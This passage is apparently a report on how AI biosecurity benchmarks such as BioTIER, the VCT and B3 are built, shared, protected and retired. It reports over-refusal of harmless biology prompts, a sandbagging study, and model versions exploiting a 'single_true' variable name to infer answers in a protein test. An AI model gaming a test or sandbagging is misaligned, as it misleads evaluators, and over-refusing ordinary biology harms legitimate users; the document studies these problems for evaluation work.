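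Governments also have to decide how much to publish. AISI has summarised advice from institutes in several countries. Canada's institute favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive biological data sets to prevent misuse and contamination. Readers could then learn what a government had tested and why, but could not check the quality of the questions. The French institute advises evaluators with limited time and access to first work out which decision a result would inform.

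SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the United States still lacks durable arrangements for government evaluation before release. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Mythos model, which let them find and repair weaknesses in computer systems. SecureBio considers this an improvised success that depended on one company's choice. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public two months later, officials had to improvise again and informally raised concerns about its safeguards.

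Early access would probably give less protection in biology than in software security. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. A government that wanted comparable protection would need to know about a dangerous capability earlier, or be able to delay the release.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so governments and other evaluators can test it without permission and for as long as they like. However, they can do this only after release, when the developer can no longer strengthen the safeguards on copies already downloaded.

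### How BioTIER scores refusals

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how well a model separates hazardous requests from harmless ones. It has 542 prompts in three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and every prompt needed unanimous approval in three rounds of expert review (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
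|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary | Everyone |

The specialists varied the length, tone and technical level of the prompts, so a model cannot do well simply by refusing any prompt that contains an alarming word.

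Each model receives two scores. The refusal score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it declines, and the answer score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Testers put every prompt to the model ten times, which gives 5,420 responses. If the developer's filter blocks a prompt, the response counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models grade the response by voting on whether it contains the specific information requested. A response that gives this information with a warning counts as an answer, and one that gives only vague or related information counts as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96 percent of the responses they judged.

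The graders do not check whether an answer is correct or usable, so a model that confidently gave useless information would lose as many marks as one that gave an accurate explanation. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the refusal score as a limit on the information a user could obtain, not as a measure of how much that information would help.

Refusal scores for 52 models ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score and answered the smallest share of harmless prompts, 76.3 percent. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, which a model with no safeguards would also do.

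The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 percent of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. It concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. But a closed model's safeguards still keep its newest abilities out of reach for those four months, and they matter more if open-weight developers use that time to improve their own safeguards.

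The refusal score also combines two different tiers of prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 66 percent corresponds to about 263 of the 398 prompts. The model could have refused all 249 prompts in the highest-risk tier and only 14 of the 149 dual-use prompts, or all the dual-use prompts and fewer than half of the highest-risk ones. The first pattern would be much less worrying, and only a breakdown by tier can show which is closer to the truth.

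More detailed breakdowns of results can help developers find specific weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues found that one theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. The paper does not name the theme, for safety reasons, but a developer that knew it could concentrate on it.

### Repeat runs

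In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models that they had tested in May. Three of the four refusal scores had changed by at least 12 percentage points, while the answer scores had changed by no more than about two. SecureBio then began testing released models regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more large changes between early October and early November.

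| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 46% → 74% | Little change |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67% → 52% | Little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80% → 68% | Little change |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 95% → 95% | Little change |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight increase |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99%, little change | 37.3% → 56.7% |

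These changes are too large to be due to chance. With ten responses to each of 144 prompts, random variation would move a score by only one or two points, but Claude Opus 5.5's answer score rose by more than 19 points in a week. A grading fault is also unlikely, because it would probably have affected many models at once, and the scores of most other models in the regular runs stayed steady.

Repeat runs can also show which layer of protection changed, because a filter's block looks different from a refusal the model writes itself. In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model. By July, almost all were filter blocks, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. SecureBio also traced the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to filters.

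The improvement in Claude Opus 5.5 matters for ordinary biologists. The model answered about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and about 82 a week later. Marshall and colleagues had found that two earlier Claude models mostly refused harmless prompts that were close to the boundary of risk. Ten of the 24 themes in this tier are close to that boundary, or about 60 prompts if the themes are equal in size. Claude Opus 5.5 first refused about 90 prompts, so at least 30 of those must have been about plainly ordinary biology. A week later it refused about 62, nearly all of which could have been borderline.

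The test results do not show why this happened, but the likely reason is that Anthropic had continued to reduce false alarms from its filters, as it stated in November. Grok 4.7's result is harder to explain. Its developer, xAI, may have loosened a filter to help legitimate users, or the fall may have been an accident. If it was deliberate, the tradeoff looks poor on these prompts, because the model answered about 34 more hazardous ones and at most about three more harmless ones. But real users ask far more harmless questions than hazardous ones, so they could benefit more than the test suggests.

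A stable score does not guarantee stable protection either. A developer could change a filter and reverse the change between two runs. Since SecureBio gives BioTIER to developers who request it, a developer could also get better at blocking BioTIER's prompts without getting better at blocking others. SecureBio's rules forbid companies from training on its tests, and the next section covers how evaluators check for such training.

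Each BioTIER question is a single, direct message, and the model has no tools. SecureBio plans to add prompts in other languages, tests of answer quality, and tests of whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Another benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, tests agents. Marshall and colleagues describe it as 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, which the agent has to notice without refusing legitimate work. An agent could refuse every openly dangerous question in BioTIER and still miss a danger that emerges only partway through a project.

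### No agreed way to judge safeguards

In June 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. Two developers can both say that their safeguards are strong without having tested them in a way that allows a comparison.

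GovAI recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests they block. BioTIER could supply much of this data. GovAI also wants a standard way to report how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards and how the model performs once they are bypassed. BioTIER does not yet cover either measure, and SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to bypassing in its GPT-5.5 assessment.

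Another recommendation is to judge safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, since the same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones for approved scientists. No single refusal rate would have described the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example.

GovAI also asks developers to explain how they reassess safeguards in light of new findings. Regular BioTIER runs can prompt such a reassessment, but they do not set a level at which a developer should act. Grok 4.7 was still well above the best open-weight model in the original study after falling to about 80 percent. Whether 80 percent is adequate depends on the model's capabilities, the information in the other 20 percent of answers, and the other protections in place.

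Current evaluations concentrate on the model's own refusals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that they do not cover all the other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI outlines a way to combine all these protections into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. It supports trusted access for vetted researchers, but wants extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions for them. Refusal tests cannot measure how carefully a company vets those researchers, even though vetting becomes one of the main protections once the restrictions are relaxed.

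## How test suites are built and shared between evaluators and developers

GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks. When two developers use different questions, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or an easier test. But every organisation that holds a copy of a test is another place it could leak from. Leaks lead to contamination, and the questions could also be dangerous in themselves, because they would show readers which problems in hazardous biology are worth solving. Evaluators therefore have to decide who may see the questions, the answers and the detailed results.

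### Who can see the questions

Some test sets are fully public. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, lists WMDP among several openly licensed sets. WMDP's MIT licence lets anyone copy and reuse it. *RefusalBench* (2026) publishes all 141 prompts in its test of refusals. Its team fixed the wording before testing any model, so they could not adjust the prompts to get a particular result.

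Outsiders can check every question in a public set and rerun the test on any new model. This is probably one reason *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI agents for biology, used WMDP as its standard point of comparison. But developers train models on text from the web, which may unintentionally include a public set. Evaluators can also run out of unused public sets. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* used the same RefusalBench prompts in two studies because no unused set of that kind was available.

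Evaluators share other test sets only with approved users. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer with its own copy can run the test as often as it likes, including on early versions of a model that no outsider sees, but the evaluator must trust every holder to keep the questions secure.

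A stricter arrangement is for the evaluator to keep the test and run it for the developer. Mueller and Donoughe list the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and World Class Biology as non-public. Having one group do all the testing also keeps the settings consistent. The questions are still not entirely secret, because a developer normally hosts its own model, so the questions pass through the developer's servers. The evaluator can avoid this only with an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers.

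SecureBio also maintains holdout sets, which it shares with no outside organisation. Each test still exposes the questions a little, because SecureBio must send them to the model, and this is a reason to use the sets sparingly.

Developers often combine these arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, which lists the public WMDP, the restricted VCT, and BioLP-bench, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in an altered laboratory procedure. The framework also lists an internal set of harmless and restricted queries that xAI developed with SecureBio. An internal set is unlikely to leak, but outsiders can't judge how hard its questions are.

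SecureBio has promised that its future reports will state which tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Readers need this information because a high score on a test that has been online for two years is weaker evidence than the same score on a private one.

### How SecureBio protects its tests

SecureBio's principles describe five main protections for its tests. The first is the canary string, a unique piece of text (such as a long random number) that an evaluator adds to its test files. If the string turns up on a website, somebody has posted a copy. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it probably saw one of the files in training. Developers can also search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it.

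Canary strings do not limit outside scrutiny, because they hide no information from readers. But they help detect only direct copies. If somebody retypes a question in a forum post, the post will not contain the string. SecureBio therefore also checks whether the tasks themselves have leaked.

SecureBio also withholds the answers and scoring information from companies when it runs a private test for them. A question is much less useful for training without its answer. A company could pay specialists to work out the answers, but theirs would often differ from SecureBio's. In the VCT, individual virologists matched the answer key on only about 22 percent of questions.

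Because developers cannot see the answer key, they cannot challenge wrong answers in it. This matters more now that some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the key. A developer that employs biologists and can read its model's reasoning would be well placed to find such errors if it could see the key.

The third protection is to report only summary statistics, so that a developer can't identify the questions its model got wrong and work on those. A developer who knows only the total learns almost nothing about individual questions, because one run through the VCT's 322 questions has 323 possible totals but 2³²² possible patterns of right and wrong answers.

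Outsiders who see only a model's total score cannot tell whether a rise from 50 to 60 percent came from better reading of images or better knowledge of virology. SecureBio partly solves this problem by publishing a separate score for the text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Scores for other broad groups of questions would tell readers more without exposing individual questions, as long as each group was large.

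Fourth, SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. The ban covers questions that reach a developer's servers during testing, where no technical measure protects them. SecureBio cannot watch a company train its models, so the ban depends largely on trust. SecureBio says its procedures would still prevent harmful misuse if a company broke its contract.

A ban on training on test questions hardly affects outside scrutiny, but it stops developers from using failed questions to correct their models. SecureBio offers other material for that purpose. According to Mueller and Donoughe, in 2025 it gave developers training data sets, and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of the data that models first learn from. Keeping this material separate from the tests is sensible, but if the same specialists decide what goes into both, any topic they overlook will be missing from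 both, and a model could pass the test while still answering questions about it.

The last protection is to compare scores on the shared questions with scores on the holdout set. A model that has memorised the shared questions should do noticeably worse on the others. How much worse depends on the size of the two sets. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on 240 shared questions and 50 percent on 80 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is

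√(0.6 × 0.4 / 240 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 percentage points. Even if the two sets were equally hard and the model had seen neither, a gap of ten points or more in one direction or the other would occur about 12 percent of the time. That is too often for the gap to serve as proof of cheating.

A model may also score lower on the holdout questions because they are harder. An evaluator can check this by giving both sets to older models that finished training before anyone wrote the test. If those models score about the same on both sets but a new model scores ten points lower on the holdout set, contamination becomes a much better explanation. This method cannot detect a developer who trains on large numbers of similar questions, because that would raise both scores. Some of that improvement might be real skill, which the test should measure.

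This comparison is the hardest of the five for outsiders to check, because only SecureBio has the holdout questions. SecureBio's principles don't state the size of the sets or how large a gap would count as a warning. It could publish both figures without revealing anything hazardous. Another evaluator or a government institute could also inspect the questions in confidence and report whether they match the shared set in subject and difficulty.

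### Building the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

A good test is worth protecting partly because it takes so much work to build. Two private firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) and described the process in three papers.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue that existing test sets can mislead because they give a total score on unconnected questions. A model might fail three-quarters of the questions but answer a quarter that together explain one dangerous task from start to finish. They also thought that earlier sets paid too little attention to attackers with limited skills and to the practical problems of an attack that are not strictly biological. They therefore mapped the whole process of an attack before writing any questions.

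| Stage | Contributors or sources | Produced | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories and their elements | 10 experts | – | 9 categories, 27 elements |
| Tasks within the elements | The same 10 experts | – | 117 |
| Queries that a task might raise | 7 experts, 8 non-specialists | 2,991 | 1,361 |
| Prompts for a model | Web-based writing, red-teaming, existing benchmarks | More than 7,000 | 1,010 |

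The ten experts had backgrounds in government, medicine, public health and policy research. They chose tasks they expected to remain relevant for at least five years, so that the structure would outlast particular technologies. At least three people, including at least one expert, then wrote queries for each task. Five people wrote queries for each task where the experts thought AI might help most. The non-specialists were included mainly to write questions that an attacker without scientific training might ask.

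The researchers kept 46 percent of the queries. They discarded those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged near-duplicates, and set aside others that concerned security in general or were already too specific. Two of the nine categories account for 547 of the remaining 1,361 queries, and the smallest has 30. An overall percentage would mainly reflect the largest categories, so evaluators need to report results for each category.

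*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into prompts. They wrote some prompts through a web-based process, obtained others from red-team exercises and took the rest from existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, checked quality and kept only prompts that were hard to answer with conventional search tools, which left about one candidate in seven. SecureBio applied a similar check to the VCT.

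The team published the categories and elements but restricts the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the list could serve as an attack plan. The Frontier Model Forum also withheld the finished set until a review of its information hazards was complete. Outsiders can therefore criticise the general structure of B3 but not the choice of tasks, where an omission would matter most. *BioVeil MATRIX* calls the framework an important step towards realistic testing but notes that it has no explicit rubric for escalation.

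### The trial run of B3

B3 has no answer key, which makes it less hazardous if it leaks but means that experts have to read every answer a model gives. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues report a trial on an open model in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (2025). They do not name the model because it seldom refused. Fifteen specialists each rated 200 to 400 answers. They scored each answer's accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10, and rated its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it.

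The answers were usually accurate (7.32 on average) but often incomplete (4.75), and the experts mostly considered them safe to publish (3.43, where 10 is most hazardous). A cautious evaluator would treat a score of 6 as a warning, and a more tolerant one would use 8. Ten percent of the answers reached 6 on all three scales, and 1 percent reached 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. The model refused only 8.1 percent of the prompts, but the team had kept refusals low to get more answers to rate, so that figure does not show how often the model would refuse an ordinary user.

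Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Ackerman and colleagues report 942 rated answers, but they also report that 124 prompts, or 10.1 percent of the total, exceeded the lower threshold for their combined risk score, which implies about 1,228 answers. The experts may have rated two answers to some prompts. Another measure counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The overall figure at the lower threshold is 47.6 percent, but the figure for each of the nine categories is above 75 percent, which is impossible if both use the same definition. The category figures may include answers that were accurate but incomplete.

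The way the team combined ratings also deserves caution, because they discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. This removes careless ratings, but it would also remove the judgement of a specialist who alone recognised a danger. Ackerman and colleagues found that this step changed the median values by less than 2 percent, but it could still matter for the few answers that this kind of test is meant to find.

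A developer could train a model to refuse B3's prompts without knowing the correct answers, so Ackerman and colleagues are too optimistic when they state that models cannot be trained on B3 because those answers are not online. They themselves suggest that a developer could give priority to the 124 worst prompts in further training, then rerun B3 before each release and use the result to decide whether to release the model. A model that had learned to refuse those 124 prompts would get a better grade even if it still answered similar ones. SecureBio's ban on training exists to prevent this. Developers could use part of B3 for training and keep the rest for testing, but then the set would no longer be a single common standard.

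### Who pays for shared tests

The Frontier Model Forum supported both the VCT and B3 through its work with the AI Safety Fund. Without shared funding, a test that every developer can use is hard to finance, because one company would bear the whole cost while its competitors benefited. That company might also prefer to keep the test to itself. The VCT cost about $400,000. Split evenly among the nine companies on SecureBio's dashboard, that would be less than $45,000 each, a small sum for most of them.

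Joint funding also makes it easier to give everyone access on the same terms. The Forum can fund work whose results are open to regulators, academics and all its members, whereas a company funding the work alone could ask for exclusive rights or early results.

The Forum's members develop the models that these tests measure, so their role in funding the tests is a concern. By choosing which projects to fund, they can affect which risks get a good test and which get none, even if they never interfere with a result. A fund with several contributors is safer than a contract with one company, since no single member can punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money. It offers less protection against a bias that all the members share, such as a preference for tests that are quick to run and unlikely to delay a release.

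The Forum has tried to limit this influence in at least one project. With Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, it funded a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide whether and when to release them. This takes the decision away from the developers, but it also lets the board withhold an important result from the public.

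SecureBio draws on a wider range of funders. Mueller and Donoughe report a multi-year grant in 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Forum, and licence agreements with several leading developers. SecureBio also won a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a part in a contract with the European Union's AI Office. With the philanthropic and government money, SecureBio can more easily withstand losing a developer's business.

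Mueller and Donoughe regard licence income as a durable way to get tests used in real decisions, which one-off grants do not guarantee. But it also gives evaluators a reason to keep selling a test after it has stopped being informative. SecureBio's dashboard reduces this risk by letting customers see when scores approach the maximum.

### A common record of scores

The dashboard, called Trends in Biology, brings together more than a dozen measures, from the VCT to tests of agents and safeguards. Cai showed an early version in December 2025. One earlier attempt at such a record, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the text-only part of the VCT had risen more than fourfold. That paper compared models only once, whereas SecureBio adds new models and tests to the dashboard as they appear.

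Developers' own reports are a poor substitute for such a record. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found large differences in how fully these reports describe the same kind of test. Reports that name the same test can also give different scores. SecureBio wrote in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 percent of published performance on ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds biological AI tools. OpenAI later reported 69 percent for the same model on six tasks. The figures probably cover different tasks or versions of the model, but a reader comparing them could mistake the difference for a change in ability.

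SecureBio avoids this by running every model in the same configuration, but that configuration may not suit every model equally well. SecureBio also reported GPT-5.6 Sol's scores without Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. They were about 54 percent on the VCT, 60 percent on molecular biology and 68 percent on World Class Biology, where the score was the same with Codex. Identical settings are best for comparing companies, but testing a model in its most favourable settings gives a better idea of how dangerous it might be.

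The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index reduces many scores to one number. Averaging them would not work, because models take different tests, and a model that took only hard ones would look weak. Epoch AI's method instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and models three and four units above it should score 95 and 98 percent.

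Results from models tested on both an old test and a new one link the two scales, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they had no test in common. Saturated tests contribute little because the formula gives smaller score gains as a model's ability rises further above a test's difficulty. Going from zero to one unit above the difficulty adds 23 points to the score, but going from three to four units above adds only three points, which is hard to distinguish from chance or errors in the answer key.

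A single index number doesn't show how often a model refused to answer, so anyone using it to judge how dangerous a model is should also look at refusal rates. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent of the pathogen test, while GPT-5.5 refused almost none of it.

### One common suite or several

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes the case for a single suite most clearly in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US government. It recommends that the government or a third party offer ready-made evaluations so that developers do not all have to build their own. It argues that a standard suite would be fair to developers, make methods more uniform and assure the public that every model had met the same standard. One body could also review the suite and update it for everyone at once. The centre was writing about specialised biological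 AI models, but these advantages apply equally to language models.

A common suite also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with ten tests to choose from can publish only the three that make its model look safest. If every developer must report the same tests, a missing result is obvious.

Developers who rely on the same test suite can all miss the same thing. SecureBio's evaluations already appear in the safety documents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If the VCT underestimates some ability, all five companies could underestimate it too, and their matching results would look like confirmation. Giving the same questions to more models would not resolve Epoch AI's doubts about how well high scores predict real risk.

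A second test suite is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. If they rely on the same experts, format and idea of the threat, both could miss it close to 30 percent of the time, and the second suite may add little information.

Several suites with separate origins already exist. RAND built a benchmark that tests whether agents can choose suitable biological software. Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), most of which include data files an agent must examine. B3 covers practical planning as well as science. Because of these differences, the suites are useful checks on one another, but their scores cannot be compared directly.

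More suites also mean more false alarms. If a safe model has a 10 percent chance of crossing the warning level on each of five tests, and the results are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of crossing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A developer that acted on every warning would often restrict a safe model, and a developer used to false alarms might ignore a real warning.

A small set of common tests, supplemented by independent suites, would avoid the worst of both problems. Every developer would report results on the common tests, and outside groups would use their own methods to look for what those tests had missed. But if SecureBio supplied both the common tests and most of the independent ones, the blind spot would remain. Funders could help by paying groups with different experts and assumptions, even when their results are harder to compare.

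## How tests go out of date and are replaced

Test suppliers have to keep replacing their tests because few stay informative for long. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it retired two of its biology tests, introduced three new ones and said it might drop two more. The retired tests had design faults, while the two under review may have become too easy. Other tests fail because a model has seen the material before, or because it refuses too many questions for its ability to be judged from the rest.

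### Saturation

WMDP, the public question set from 2024, is a clear case of saturation. OpenAI's o1, a model from the same year, scored about 87 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's newest models scored 84.8 percent on 400 of the questions. The two figures probably come from different selections of questions, so the lower score doesn't mean that models have got worse. Still, scores showed no visible improvement after about two years of rapid progress. OpenAI used the 400 questions to study whether a model could underperform on purpose without detection. That study needs questions the model can normally answer, so a saturated test is suitable. OpenAI does not use WMDP to assess biological capability.

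A test can lose most of its value long before models reach 100 percent. On OpenAI's 60-question set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the published scores imply that GPT-6 Astra got about six questions wrong and refused about 16. If OpenAI counts refusals as correct, a better model could gain at most about six questions, and a gain of three or four on such a short test could easily be due to chance. Earlier models had also cleared the 80 percent threshold once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, so evaluators learn little when another model passes.

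OpenAI considers TroubleshootingBench nearly saturated but does not explain why. GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after the adjustment, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps the best achievable score is well below 100 percent because some of the marking is too strict. Or perhaps the 36.4 percent threshold is no longer useful. If every new flagship model clears it, doing so no longer serves as a warning, even though the test may still show which model is better.

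Models have been clearing OpenAI's threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) since 2024, but the test still distinguishes between models, partly because of its all-or-nothing marking. In the earlier example of six independent statements per question, judging 95 percent of statements correctly instead of 92 percent would raise the score from 61 to 74 percent, and 98 percent would raise it to 89 percent. Small improvements near the top therefore remain visible for longer than they would in an ordinary multiple-choice test, at least until errors in the answer key obscure them.

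OpenAI has been slow to retire the two tests it doubts. It first said they might be saturated in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, but was still using TroubleshootingBench on 30 October for its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum doesn't list the 60-question set under its old name, but it does list a test called "Biorisk knowledge", which could be the same set. In November, the GPT-6.2 system card still included a group of tests for the High level, and OpenAI again treated the model as High.

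An easy test can be worth keeping for a while, because it takes few resources to run and a low score from a small or specialised model would still be informative. Dropping tests can also change how worrying a model looks. GPT-6 Astra passed three of OpenAI's four High tests after adjustment. Without the two under review, it would have passed the VCT and failed ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which looks less worrying even though the model would be the same. If OpenAI retires those two tests without adding harder tests of the same skills, readers could mistake the change in its suite for a change in its models.

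### Contamination and shortcuts

The clearest recent case of contamination comes from ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the result is inflated, because the model may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

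OpenAI responded by building a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. This version was needed to tell how much of the original score came from memory. GPT-6 Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination did not explain the whole advantage.

Biologists can't produce new test material as easily, because a new result takes an experiment. OpenAI's use of private procedures and unpublished data protects against contamination but not saturation. TroubleshootingBench may be going out of date even though its procedures were never online.

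A model can also do well by taking a shortcut, even if it has never seen the questions. In a test like the VCT, true statements might tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than false ones, and a model that had learned to spot such a pattern could outscore virologists without knowing more virology. This is a well-known weakness of tests with answer options, and SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as an updated version that is more resistant to shortcuts.

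GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 percent on the original VCT and 57.7 percent on VCT-v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both. If shortcuts had accounted for much of the original scores, both models should have done noticeably worse on the new version, unless its questions were easier in some other way.

How much these near-equal scores rule out depends on how SecureBio changed the questions. If VCT-v2 consisted of 322 entirely new questions, the difference between a model's two scores would have a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. A shortcut worth five or six points could go unnoticed if the new questions happened to be slightly easier. Testing a second model would barely reduce this uncertainty, since it would face the same questions. If SecureBio kept the original scenarios and rewrote the answer options, the comparison would be more precise, but a model that had memorised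 the scenarios might do well on both versions. The scores are good evidence against a large shortcut in these two models, but weaker evidence against contamination, which SecureBio checks for with its holdout sets. Other companies' models might rely on shortcuts more.

### A clue in the set-up

One of the tests that OpenAI retired in September accidentally revealed part of the answer. It used unpublished laboratory results on whether designed proteins bind to a target. Each problem presented five similar proteins designed for the same spot on the target, exactly one of which bound to it. The data covered 43 targets and 492 such spots. OpenAI chose proteins that AlphaFold 2, a widely used tool for predicting protein structures, rated highly, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the one with the best rating.

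OpenAI did not tell the model how many of the five worked, because a scientist would not know either. But the computer environment contained a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI examined transcripts of the tests and found that some interim versions of its models had worked out from this name that only one answer was right.

The variable name could have raised scores considerably by revealing that exactly one of the five proteins worked. Suppose an answer counts only if it names the working protein and no other. A model that marked each protein at random as working or not would be right one time in 32, or about 3 percent, while a model that used the clue and picked one at random would be right 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's warning threshold was 30 percent, so the clue could have taken a model more than half of the way there without any knowledge of biology. Versions that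 used the clue also had an easier test than versions that did not, which spoiled comparisons between them.

The clue did not inflate GPT-6 Astra's published score, which was zero for both the standard and helpful-only versions. With one problem for each of the 492 spots, random marking would produce about 15 correct answers, so a zero suggests a systematic pattern in the answers, such as naming no protein or naming several, more than a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent, but the difference does not show that the newer model had less knowledge of proteins.

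Renaming the variable would have removed the clue, so this fault alone didn't force OpenAI to drop the test. The company had begun working on replacements before it tested GPT-6 Astra, and wanted tests that were more informative and reflected the threat more closely. OpenAI fixed a simpler mistake in HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, by correcting the scores. It had configured the test wrongly, and revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after publishing the system card.

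Somebody had to look at what the models did in each run, not just at their scores, to find the variable name. SecureBio reads transcripts for the same purpose. On ABC-Bench, for example, it found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made basic programming errors, such as wrong indentation in a script. Those errors lowered its score even though they had little to do with what the test was meant to measure.

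### Another model as the answer key

In the other retired test, a model had to redesign a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters so that a given transcription factor would bind to it as strongly as possible. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. The test had 50 problems for each of 11 transcription factors, or 550 in all.

OpenAI scored each design with BPNet, a family of AI models that predict how strongly these proteins bind, rather than by making the DNA and measuring the binding. It then compared the design with one from Ledidi, a freely available design program. The threshold was a 90 percent win rate over Ledidi. GPT-6 Astra won 11.27 percent of the time, which matches 62 of the 550 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7 percent.

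BPNet sometimes overrates a sequence, so a design can get a high score even if it would bind poorly in a laboratory. Searching for the highest possible score makes this more likely, because the search favours sequences BPNet overrates. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a new model was better at biology or was reproducing BPNet's mistakes.

A low score was also hard to interpret. Ledidi is a gradient-based method, so it repeatedly adjusts a sequence in whichever direction raises a predictive model's output. If it used the same BPNet models that did the scoring, it was directly optimising the score. A language model with a sound understanding of DNA could lose to it nearly nine times in ten for that reason alone.

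Answer keys written by people contain mistakes too, as SecureBio has found with its question sets. But experts can discuss a disputed question and change the answer, whereas only a laboratory experiment can show where BPNet is wrong. OpenAI decided to focus on tests based on such experiments, and all four of its current tests for the Critical level use laboratory data.

OpenAI's choice of tests to retire was not self-serving in this case, because GPT-6 Astra was far below the threshold on both, and dropping them removed two reassuring results. A developer has a stronger motive to drop a test on which its model has crossed a warning level. TroubleshootingBench is such a test, so OpenAI has good reason to announce its doubts about the test in advance, as it has done, and to explain them more fully.

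### When a model refuses most of a test

Strong safeguards in a model can make a test unusable even when nothing is wrong with the test's questions or scoring. This happened when SecureBio ran ABLE, its series of protein-design tasks, on GPT-5.5, even though SecureBio doubled the usual number of runs.

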